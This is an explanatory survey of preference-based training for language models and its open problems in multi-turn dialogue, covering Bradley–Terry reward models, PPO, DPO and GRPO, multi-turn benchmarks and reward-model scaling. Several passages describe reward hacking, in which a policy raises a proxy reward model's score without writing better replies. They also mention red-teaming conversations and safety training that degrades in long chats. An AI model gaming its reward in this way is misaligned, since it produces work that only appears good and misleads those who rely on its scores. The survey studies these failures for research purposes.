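# Preference-Based Alignment of Larger Models and Multi-Turn Dialogue: Open Challenges

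## What is preference-based training, and what changes when a conversation has many turns?

Preference-based training improves a language model using judgements about which of two replies is better. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the internet, but this alone does not make it answer questions well. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" after only this first training. It continued with the right name and then a long run of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size that had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

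Developers usually start by training a model to imitate good answers. But for much of what people ask, nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good, while most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The best-known method that uses these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned high rewards. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply a probability.

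Preference training is now one of several stages that follow a model's initial training. Lambert lists the others as imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning with *checkable rewards*, which a program computes by checking an answer or running a unit test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that checkable rewards have become the standard in mathematics and code because they sustain much longer training. It argues that preference judgements remain valuable in open-ended tasks such as counselling and creative writing, where no program can verify a reply. Most long conversations with people are closer to these open-ended tasks.

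### From a comparison to a reward

Training starts from a model that already follows instructions. For a prompt x, the model writes two replies, A and B, and a person or another model marks the better one. That judgement is one *comparison*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected comparisons faster by asking labellers to rank four to nine replies at once, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

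Next, the comparisons have to become a score. Developers take a copy of the language model and replace its output layer, so that it reads a prompt and a reply and produces a single number, r. This is the *preference model*, the most common kind of *reward model*. Labellers never supply numbers, only choices, so the training needs a formula that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

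P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the preference model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a labeller prefers A. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

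Developers fit the model by adjusting its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison that A won, the loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training on the second case moves the two scores towards each other, and eventually past each other if labellers keep choosing replies like B.

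The formula assumes that one scale underlies all the choices, so it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, call this assumption potentially limiting and work directly with the probability of winning a comparison. The scores can still be informative in practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the predicted probabilities with people's choices. They found that a preference model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, while one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. The match holds for replies like those in the training data, but it weakens as training pushes scores far above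 the scores of those replies.

The last step changes the policy. It writes replies, the preference model scores them, and training raises the expected score while charging for any drift from the starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and y is π's reply to x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's replies. A reply that is twice as likely under the new policy as under the old model contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The factor β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

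The penalty exists because the preference model is only accurate on text similar to what it learned from. A policy that moves far enough away will produce low-quality replies that score highly, a failure known as over-optimisation or reward hacking. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert describes much RLHF research as a study of how to use a "KL budget", the distance a policy may move from its starting point. There is no standard strength for the penalty. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary at that level, while *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 0.04. Reward scales differ between projects, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

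### PPO, DPO and GRPO

A reply is a string of discrete tokens, so developers cannot optimize the objective above simply by differentiating the score with respect to the policy's weights. The literature on working around this focuses mainly on three algorithms.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the oldest of them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, well before anyone applied it to chatbots. The policy writes a batch of replies and the preference model scores them. A second network, the *value function*, predicts the score expected at each point in a reply. The *advantage*, Â, is the actual outcome minus this prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. To reuse a batch for several updates without destabilising the policy, PPO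 tracks the ratio ρ between a token's new and old probability and maximises min(ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â). With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20 per cent does not increase this objective further. On seven robot tasks, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 the best result, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit on the updates.

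Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply to x, which is far too expensive to compute. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Since A and B answer the same prompt, the Z terms cancel, and a loss remains that a developer can compute from the comparisons alone:

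L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)] )

In this formula A is the reply that the labeller preferred. At the start π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. DPO takes relatively little compute because the policy generates no replies during training. This also means that DPO is not *on-policy*. It learns from a fixed set of replies, which may have been generated by an earlier version of the model or by a different model.

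Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the sampling and drops the value function. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train, since the reward model usually scores only the last token of a reply. GRPO instead lets the policy write a group of G replies to the same prompt and takes the group's average as the expectation:

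A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

If four replies receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and their advantages are −0.3, −0.1, 0 and +0.4. Every token in a reply receives that reply's advantage, and the clipped update works as in PPO. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, but Baldo and colleagues omit this step. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 replies. GRPO works equally well with a preference model's score, a judge model's verdict or a checkable reward, which helps explain why its use has spread.

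### The two papers of 2022

Lambert traces the modern method to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared short clips of programs learning to play Atari games. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, first for narrow tasks such as summarising. In two 2022 papers, researchers used it to train general assistants.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked replies, and the team trained the model with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. In 85 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size. Chat made up only 8.4 per cent of the prompts in the comparison data, while text generation made up 45.6 per cent.

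Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, collected their comparisons inside conversations. A crowdworker talked with the model about any topic and, at each of the model's turns, saw two replies and picked one. The conversation then continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers in the helpfulness task picked the better reply, while those in the "red-teaming" task, who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour, picked the worse one.

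Each choice became part of the conversation's history, so helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on and red-teaming ones to deteriorate. Bai and colleagues came to regard the deterioration as a mistake. Beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request would look like, because the data contained few good ones. This is early evidence that how people collect histories affects what a policy can learn from them.

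The team trained the policy one reply at a time. They took each prompt from the comparisons, had the policy write one response, and scored it with the preference model. The paper describes a full conversation as a "trajectory", the reinforcement-learning term for a sequence of decisions, but no user answered the response during training, and the reward did not depend on what a person would have said next.

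### From one choice to a sequence of choices

Ouyang and colleagues call their training environment a *bandit*. It presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, returns a reward and ends the episode. As Lambert points out, the response has no influence on the next prompt. Training therefore never rewards a policy for how its response affects later turns.

Describing a conversation requires a richer framework, the *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this framework to describe a dialogue of H turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The user opens with x₁, the policy replies with y₁, the user answers with x₂, and so on.

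- The state s_h is the history: everything up to and including the user's message at turn h, so s_h = (x₁, y₁, …, x_h).
- The action is the whole reply y_h, which the policy draws from π(· | s_h).
- The transition is the user's next message. It is random, with a distribution T(· | s_h, y_h), and the next state is the old history plus the reply plus that message.
- The final reward r(s_{H+1}) arrives once, after turn H, and scores the complete conversation.

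A bandit is the special case H = 1.

The main new element in a multi-turn conversation is the user's message. Writing a single reply also takes many steps, one for each token, and researchers sometimes treat those steps as a Markov decision process. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that the transitions in this process are known and deterministic, because each new state is the old text plus one token. The process lacks a reward, which developers have to learn from data. A dialogue also lacks a reward, and it adds a user whose words the policy can influence but not choose.

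Since the reward comes only at the end, an early reply has no score of its own. Reinforcement learning fills the hole with the *Q-value*:

Q_h(s_h, y_h) = E[ r(s_{H+1}) | history s_h, reply y_h, then continue with π ]

This is the expected final reward if the model gives this reply now and then continues as usual, averaged over everything the user and the model might say in the rest of the conversation.

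An example with invented numbers shows how judging a reply by its Q-value differs from judging the reply alone. A user asks an assistant to book a flight to Portland, which could be the one in Oregon or the one in Maine. If the assistant books Oregon at once, that suits 70 per cent of users, whose conversations end with a score of 1. The others have to notice the error and undo it, and their conversations end at 0.2. The Q-value of booking is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the assistant instead asks which Portland, 95 per cent of users answer and end at 0.9, a little lower because of the extra step, while 5 per cent give up and end at 0. The Q-value of asking is about 0.86. A labeller who sees only the two first replies may well prefer the booking, because it looks like a finished job.

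Lang and colleagues also argue that a rater can hardly tell whether a clarifying question is the better reply without seeing how the user reacts and what the model does with the answer. In their other example, a seller names a price that seems too high, which looks like a blunder at that turn but may be part of a strategy that raises the final price. They conclude that people should compare whole conversations, and warn that comparing intermediate replies can introduce harmful biases.

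The problem does not arise at the last turn. No user message follows y_H, so its Q-value is just the reward and the single-reply method is correct. *Last-turn training*, the simplest way to handle dialogue data, relies on this. It treats the recorded history as one long fixed prompt and trains only the final reply. Gao and colleagues note that Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's conversations in this way. This method does not train earlier replies for their effect on later turns.

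Lang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two policies over a whole conversation equals the expected sum of their divergences at each turn. The user's replies add nothing to this sum because the same user would react to the same history in the same way under either policy. A divergence of 5 at each turn therefore adds up to 50 over ten turns, so a budget that looks modest for one reply allows a large divergence over a dialogue.

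DPO and GRPO also rely on replies that share a prompt. Two conversations with the same opening message share a prompt only at the first turn. By the second turn their histories differ, so the Z terms in DPO's derivation no longer cancel turn by turn. GRPO can still average the final rewards of several conversations with the same opening, but then every turn in a conversation gets the same advantage, including the bad turns of a good conversation. Gao and colleagues restore matched pairs with *resets*, in which they feed a partial conversation to the model again and let it continue twice from the same point. A program can easily restart this way, but a live person cannot forget earlier messages. In their experiments, another language model played the user.

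Multi-turn training can also do without scores. Lang and colleagues define a Q-value at each turn as the probability that the finished conversation would beat one from a rival policy, minus the KL penalty from that turn on. The rival always starts from the opening message, even when the policy being evaluated is already at turn five, because a good policy should also beat rivals that would have avoided the current history altogether.

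The term "multi-turn" has no settled meaning in the wider literature. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that some papers use it for a single query during which the model calls tools, which makes results hard to compare across papers. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes ordinary preference training as a degenerate decision process under full observation, and models agents as working with partial observations of their surroundings. In a conversation, the text likewise does not fully reveal the user's goals and moods. The history can still be treated as the state, since the distribution T can average over all the users who might have written those messages. But the policy often has to find out what the user wants, so a reply can be valuable for the information it brings in.

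### Obstacles on the way to long conversations

The definitions extend to any number of turns, but applying them runs into a series of difficulties.

- Models that handle a complete request well can do worse when the user spreads the same request over several messages.
- It is uncertain how far larger models and more comparisons help, since a policy can keep raising a preference model's score without writing better replies.
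- A person who compares two whole conversations has to read much more than one who compares two replies, so each judgement costs more.
- Most preference models learned from judgements of single replies, and their scores may not carry over to a dialogue as a whole.
- Last-turn training prepares a policy for histories that other models helped to write, and in use the policy meets histories of its own making, a *distribution shift*.
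- One verdict on a ten-turn conversation leaves open which of the turns earned it, the problem of *credit assignment*.
- Training on complete conversations requires somebody to play the user, and a language model in that role (a *user simulator*) may not behave as people do.
- Real users leave signs of satisfaction or annoyance behind, but those signs are hard to read and may reward the wrong things.
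- Checkable rewards cover only what a program can test, and *rubrics*, written lists of criteria for a judge model, cover only what their authors thought to write down.

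## How much worse do models do when a task is spread over many turns?

Fifteen language models scored 39 per cent lower on average when a simulated user gave them a task piece by piece instead of all at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured this by running the same tasks both ways. Most earlier multi-turn tests used conversations in which each turn is a separate small task. A low score on such a test could come from the conversation or from the difficulty of the tasks.

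### Splitting an instruction into pieces

Laban and colleagues began with benchmark instructions that contain all the information needed to answer. In one, a school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. They used a language model to split such instructions into pieces called shards, then checked and edited every result by hand. The first shard always gives the overall goal, which here is to find how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Each of the others adds one detail. A model that answers after receiving the rate and the target, but before receiving the detail about melting, will give three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

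Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the pieces of the instruction and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and rewording it slightly. The model under test isn't told that more details are coming. Whenever it gives a full answer, the benchmark's usual grader scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out, and the best answer counts. This gives the multi-turn setting an advantage, since a model gets several attempts there but only one when it receives the whole instruction at once.

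The team prepared about 600 instructions for six tasks and ran each instruction ten times per model and setting, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Their 2025 scores, averaged over the models, are shown below on a scale from 0 to 100. The summary scores cover only 13 models because the documents were too long for the other two.

| Task | Whole instruction | One piece per turn | Relative loss |
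|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 51 | 30% |
| Database queries | 88 | 36 | 59% |
| Calls to software tools | 90 | 51 | 44% |
| Maths problems | 87 | 60 | 31% |
| Table captions | 36 | 24 | 32% |
| Summaries with citations | 22 | 14 | 36% |

Some accounts give the drop as 35 per cent, a figure from a caption in the May 2025 preprint. The preprint's abstract and results both give 39, and Laban and colleagues changed the caption to 39 in the 2026 conference version. Their scores support 39, since the average model kept 61 per cent of its original score. They don't explain the 35, so it is probably a leftover. The introduction to both versions also describes a fall from 90 to 65 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with average scores of about 66 for whole instructions and 39 for split ones.

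The rewording explains little of the loss, since the models kept 95 per cent of their original score when the team put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Multiple turns alone are not enough to cause the loss either. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated German documents about as well when they received two sentences at a time as when they received the whole text. Unlike a new requirement in a programming task, which can change the entire program, a new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones.

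### Aptitude and reliability

Laban and colleagues divide the drop in performance into two parts, both calculated from a model's ten scores on each instruction. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of those scores, roughly the model's best performance. *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between good runs and bad ones. When the instructions were split over many turns, aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability rose by 112 per cent. Good and bad runs of the same model on the same instruction were then about 50 points apart.

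An example from their appendix shows that the same drop in average score can come from lower aptitude or lower reliability. Suppose a model solves nine out of ten instructions every time, and splitting them across turns lowers its average from 90 to 60. It may now solve six instructions every time and never solve the other four, so its aptitude falls to 60 and its unreliability stays at zero. Or it may solve each of nine instructions in six or seven of every ten runs, so its aptitude stays at 90 but its unreliability rises to 90.

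The measure is coarse on the four of six tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. If a model solves an instruction in two to eight of its ten runs, that instruction scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. A model that became moderately worse at everything would therefore look mostly unreliable. The safer reading is that the models can often still find the right answer, but users can't count on getting it.

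Models that did better with complete instructions were not much less affected when the instructions were split over several turns. GPT-4.1 and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B both lost about 38 per cent of their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most reliable model on complete instructions, but its unreliability rose from 13 to 50 when they were split. Llama 3.1 8B's unreliability rose only from 49 to 56. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, lost about as much as the other models.

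Splitting a task over just two turns can make a model less reliable. In a smaller experiment with 31 complex instructions, Laban and colleagues split each one into anything from two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the whole instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of tokens, didn't solve the problem. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on whole instructions from 18 to 3, but unreliability on split instructions stayed around 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A difference of one token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

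The conversation logs suggest several causes:

- Models answer too early. On the Python and maths tasks, conversations scored 31 on average if the model made its first full attempt in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 if it waited until the last fifth.
- They build on their own wrong answers. Even the correct programs were 27 per cent longer after a split conversation than after a complete instruction.
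- They neglect the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20 per cent of citations went to documents from that turn, against 8 per cent for documents from the second or third.

The timing result is only a correlation. A model may hold back on some instructions for reasons that also make them easier to solve.

Newer models do a little better. Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent by February 2026. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on the Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the single-turn baseline as the bulleted list, and the 2025 models lost about 36 per cent against that baseline. These results also predate the models that OpenAI and Anthropic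 released from mid-2026.

### Unreliable models or misunderstood users?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree about the cause. They consider an early guess a sensible reaction to an incomplete request, because preference training rewards helpfulness and often penalizes evasive replies. They think the trouble starts afterwards, when the simulated user adds the next detail without objecting to a wrong guess and the model takes this as agreement.

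They express this by splitting a model's performance into two factors:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) · P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is how well the model carries out a request it understands, and the second is how well it works out the request from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that only the second factor gets worse over many turns. If users leave out details, the model falls back on what an average user would want. A larger model would still do this, just with a more accurate idea of the average user.

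As evidence that size doesn't help, they cite a constant degradation of about 60 per cent across the models in the 2025 study, but that is roughly the share of the score that the models kept. The models lost about 39 per cent, with individual losses ranging from 34 to 50 per cent.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is a *mediator*, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. To guide the mediator, they took five instructions per task on which a model had failed in conversation but succeeded in a single turn, and had a language model derive general rules by comparing the failures with the successes. They tested the system in February 2026 on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. They put the pieces into a logical order and ran everything five times.

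| Model | Whole instruction | One piece per turn | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 54 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91 | 49 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 95 | 61 | 82 |

The 91 for GPT-5.2 is the mean of its four task scores (the paper reports 92.7). In each case the mediator recovered about three fifths of the loss. Simple forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, since a memory system that retrieves earlier facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only three points.

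The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Liu and colleagues are right, better models should still lose about as much when the user is passive, but most of the loss should disappear when the user objects to wrong guesses. If Laban and colleagues are right that the model itself is unreliable, a model could learn to wait before answering and to abandon its earlier answers, even with a passive user. Objections would help only partly while the wrong answers remained in the conversation.

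In an experiment by Laban and colleagues, the user ended a split conversation by telling the model that its answers had been wrong and listing every requirement again. GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59 to 77, compared with 91 when the same list came at the start of a fresh conversation. For GPT-4o-mini, the three scores were 50, 67 and 84. The correction recovered only about half of the loss, even though it included complete information. Missing information and a user who doesn't point out errors can't explain the other half, so the earlier conversation itself must lower the score.

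The mediator experiment doesn't separate the effect of clarifying the request from the effect of removing wrong answers, because the mediator is told to ignore the assistant's replies and so does both at once. GPT-4o-mini scored 74 with the mediator, but 84 when it was given a plain list of the pieces in a fresh conversation. These scores come from different experiments, but the model's scores on whole instructions were nearly identical in both. Much of the improvement may therefore require no special insight into what the user meant. The benchmark also couldn't show whether learning a person's habits helps, because the same program played every user.

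Results conflict on whether better models help. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 lost 47 per cent, while the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini lost 38. The rerun by Laban's team found a modest improvement among newer models. Training that rewards a model for withholding an answer until it has enough information tests this more directly, because the user stays just as passive.

### When every message is complete

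*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conversations in which each message is complete and makes sense on its own. The benchmark takes single instructions from AlpacaEval, a widely used chat test, and puts related questions and answers before them, for a total of up to eight user turns. GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies, so every model gets the same history and writes only the last reply.

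In the "Self" version of the test, a judge model, GPT-4.1, compares this last reply with the same model's reply to the instruction alone. A score of 50 means that the judge prefers each about equally often, and a lower score means that the model tends to do worse late in a conversation. The "Absolute" version compares the last reply with GPT-4's answer to the instruction alone. These are the scores from March 2026:

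| Model | Self | Absolute | AlpacaEval (single turn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9 | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0 | 52.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 48.5 | 67.7 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2 | 18.7 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5 | 26.3 | 27.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 41.1 | 68.2 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 82.1 | 83.5 |

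All of the ten models except Qwen 3 8B score below 50. Misunderstanding the user is unlikely to explain this, because the last message contains the whole request. But the effect looks much milder than in split conversations. GPT-5.2's late replies still win almost half the time, and its Absolute score is only about one point below its single-turn result.

Style could also explain part of the difference. A model that has just seen several answers by GPT-4 may imitate their length and tone, and the judge may prefer the model's usual style. The Absolute scores correct for length, but the Self scores are uncorrected win rates.

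In all three open families, the larger model's Self score is 3.7 to 4.9 points lower than the smaller model's. This is weak evidence that size makes the problem worse, because there are only two sizes per family, each score comes from a single run, and the two Olmo models belong to different versions. Even if size had no effect, the larger model would score lower in all three families one time in eight. The larger model's replies are also compared with a better single-turn reply. Olmo 3.1 32B has the lowest Self score in the table, but its late replies beat GPT-4's far more often than the 7B model's do.

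Graf and colleagues then tried to close the gap through training. They took real user prompts and had GPT-4.1 write earlier user messages to precede them, either paraphrases of the prompt or related questions. It wrote each message independently of the others, so there was no need to simulate a user who reacts to each reply. Some of the training sets also contained *self-talk*, conversations in which a language model plays both sides. For preference training, they treated a strong model's reply as better than a weak one's, for example GPT-4.1's over GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so they needed no new human judgements.

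Graf and colleagues added 10,000 to 20,000 of these conversations to the training of Olmo 3 7B. With DPO, the Self score rose from 35.0 to as much as 44.2. Scores on two single-turn tests stayed almost the same: IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as word limits, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, raised the Self score by more, from 30.1 to 42.9, but IFEval fell from 81.3 to 76.7 and MMLU from 66.7 to 61.4. Graf and colleagues suspect that imitation depends more on the quality of the examples than DPO does, and they recommend either using preference training or having a strong model write the examples.

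Training on only the first turn of each conversation keeps much of the gain. When the team cut 10,000 conversations to their first turn, DPO still raised the Self score from 35.0 to 38.9, compared with 40.9 for the full conversations. With supervised fine-tuning, the shortened data gave 40.2 and the full data 41.9. The extra turns mattered more for the gap between the Absolute and AlpacaEval scores. After DPO on the one-turn data, that gap was 11.5 points because the single-turn score had improved so much. It was 6.2 points with the full conversations and 1.3 with 20,000 full conversations.

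### Safety in long conversations

A model can also become less safe as a conversation continues. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions an intention to die, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI published no figures on how often this happened.

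OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported progress. The company built a new set of long conversations from realistic scenarios in which models were especially likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models remained over 95 per cent reliable in them.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported results from training ChatGPT to notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. For example, a question that seems harmless by itself may be dangerous from someone who has hinted at harming themselves. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others.

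These seem to be relative gains, although OpenAI doesn't give the rates before or after. A relative gain of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent, or from 60 to 90. The starting rate can't have been higher than two thirds, so these tests must differ from the ones on which OpenAI had estimated a rate of over 95 per cent in October. OpenAI designed these internal tests to be difficult, and they don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

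Developers now test for such failures more routinely. In July 2026, OpenAI included mental health tests with adversarial simulated users in its safety report on GPT-5.6. For an update in August, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for most use. The results may not hold at higher settings.

Single-turn and multi-turn safety don't always change together. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. It also found that Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour was in line with that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8, except that its replies in sensitive situations were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should be. Both findings compare one model with another, so they don't show whether either model's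 replies become less safe as a conversation goes on.

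## Do larger models make preference training more reliable?

Larger reward models usually give a better training signal, but larger policies tend to gain less from the same reward model. Too much training against any reward model can undo the gains. "Scaling" can refer to the size of the reward model, the size of the policy, or the amount of optimisation, meaning how far training pushes the policy towards higher scores. Developers often increase all three together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an improvement.

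Most experiments on these questions use single replies rather than whole conversations, and models far smaller than the largest deployed ones. The largest policy in the experiments below has 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and most have fewer than 10 billion.

### Early results on size

Before preference training was common in chatbots, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that models trained to rank replies did much better than models trained to imitate good ones, and often improved faster with size. Models that learned only a two-way distinction scaled much like the imitation models.

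Bai and colleagues found that the accuracy of their preference models rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy rose in a similar way with the number of comparisons. The trend was less regular on some data, including an older collection of comparisons between summaries.

Preference training also affected a model's other abilities differently depending on its size. According to Canale's summary of the 2022 results in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), the training made models below about 10 billion parameters worse on standard tests but improved models with 13 and 52 billion. We can't tell from these experiments whether the size of the reward model or the policy mattered more, because the team enlarged both together.

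### How far can a policy follow its reward model?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied one quantity at a time. Measuring real quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They trained the policy using only a proxy's scores. Since the gold model could grade any reply at any point, they could see when a rising proxy score no longer meant better replies.

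They used each proxy for reinforcement learning with PPO and for *best-of-n* sampling, which samples n replies from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. Both methods shift the distribution of replies away from the starting policy, and KL divergence measures the shift. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 replies and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

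With d as the square root of this KL divergence and the gold score set to zero at the start, the results fitted two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how much the proxy's errors lower it as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

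An example with invented values shows where quality peaks. Let α be 1 and β be 0.4 in the reinforcement learning curve. Its slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5. The peak is therefore at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20, and the gold score there is β × d, or 1.8. Further training lowers the score, and at d = 12.2 the policy is no better than when it started, although the proxy may still report progress. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the height, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.)

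Larger proxy reward models had a lower β. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same at every proxy size, so the whole benefit came from the lower β. If β falls from 0.40 to 0.35 in the example, the peak rises from 1.8 to 2.2 and moves from a KL divergence of 20 to 41. A larger reward model therefore lets training go further before quality declines, but it doesn't prevent the decline.

The researchers attribute most of the decline to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra length has stopped helping.

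Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though.

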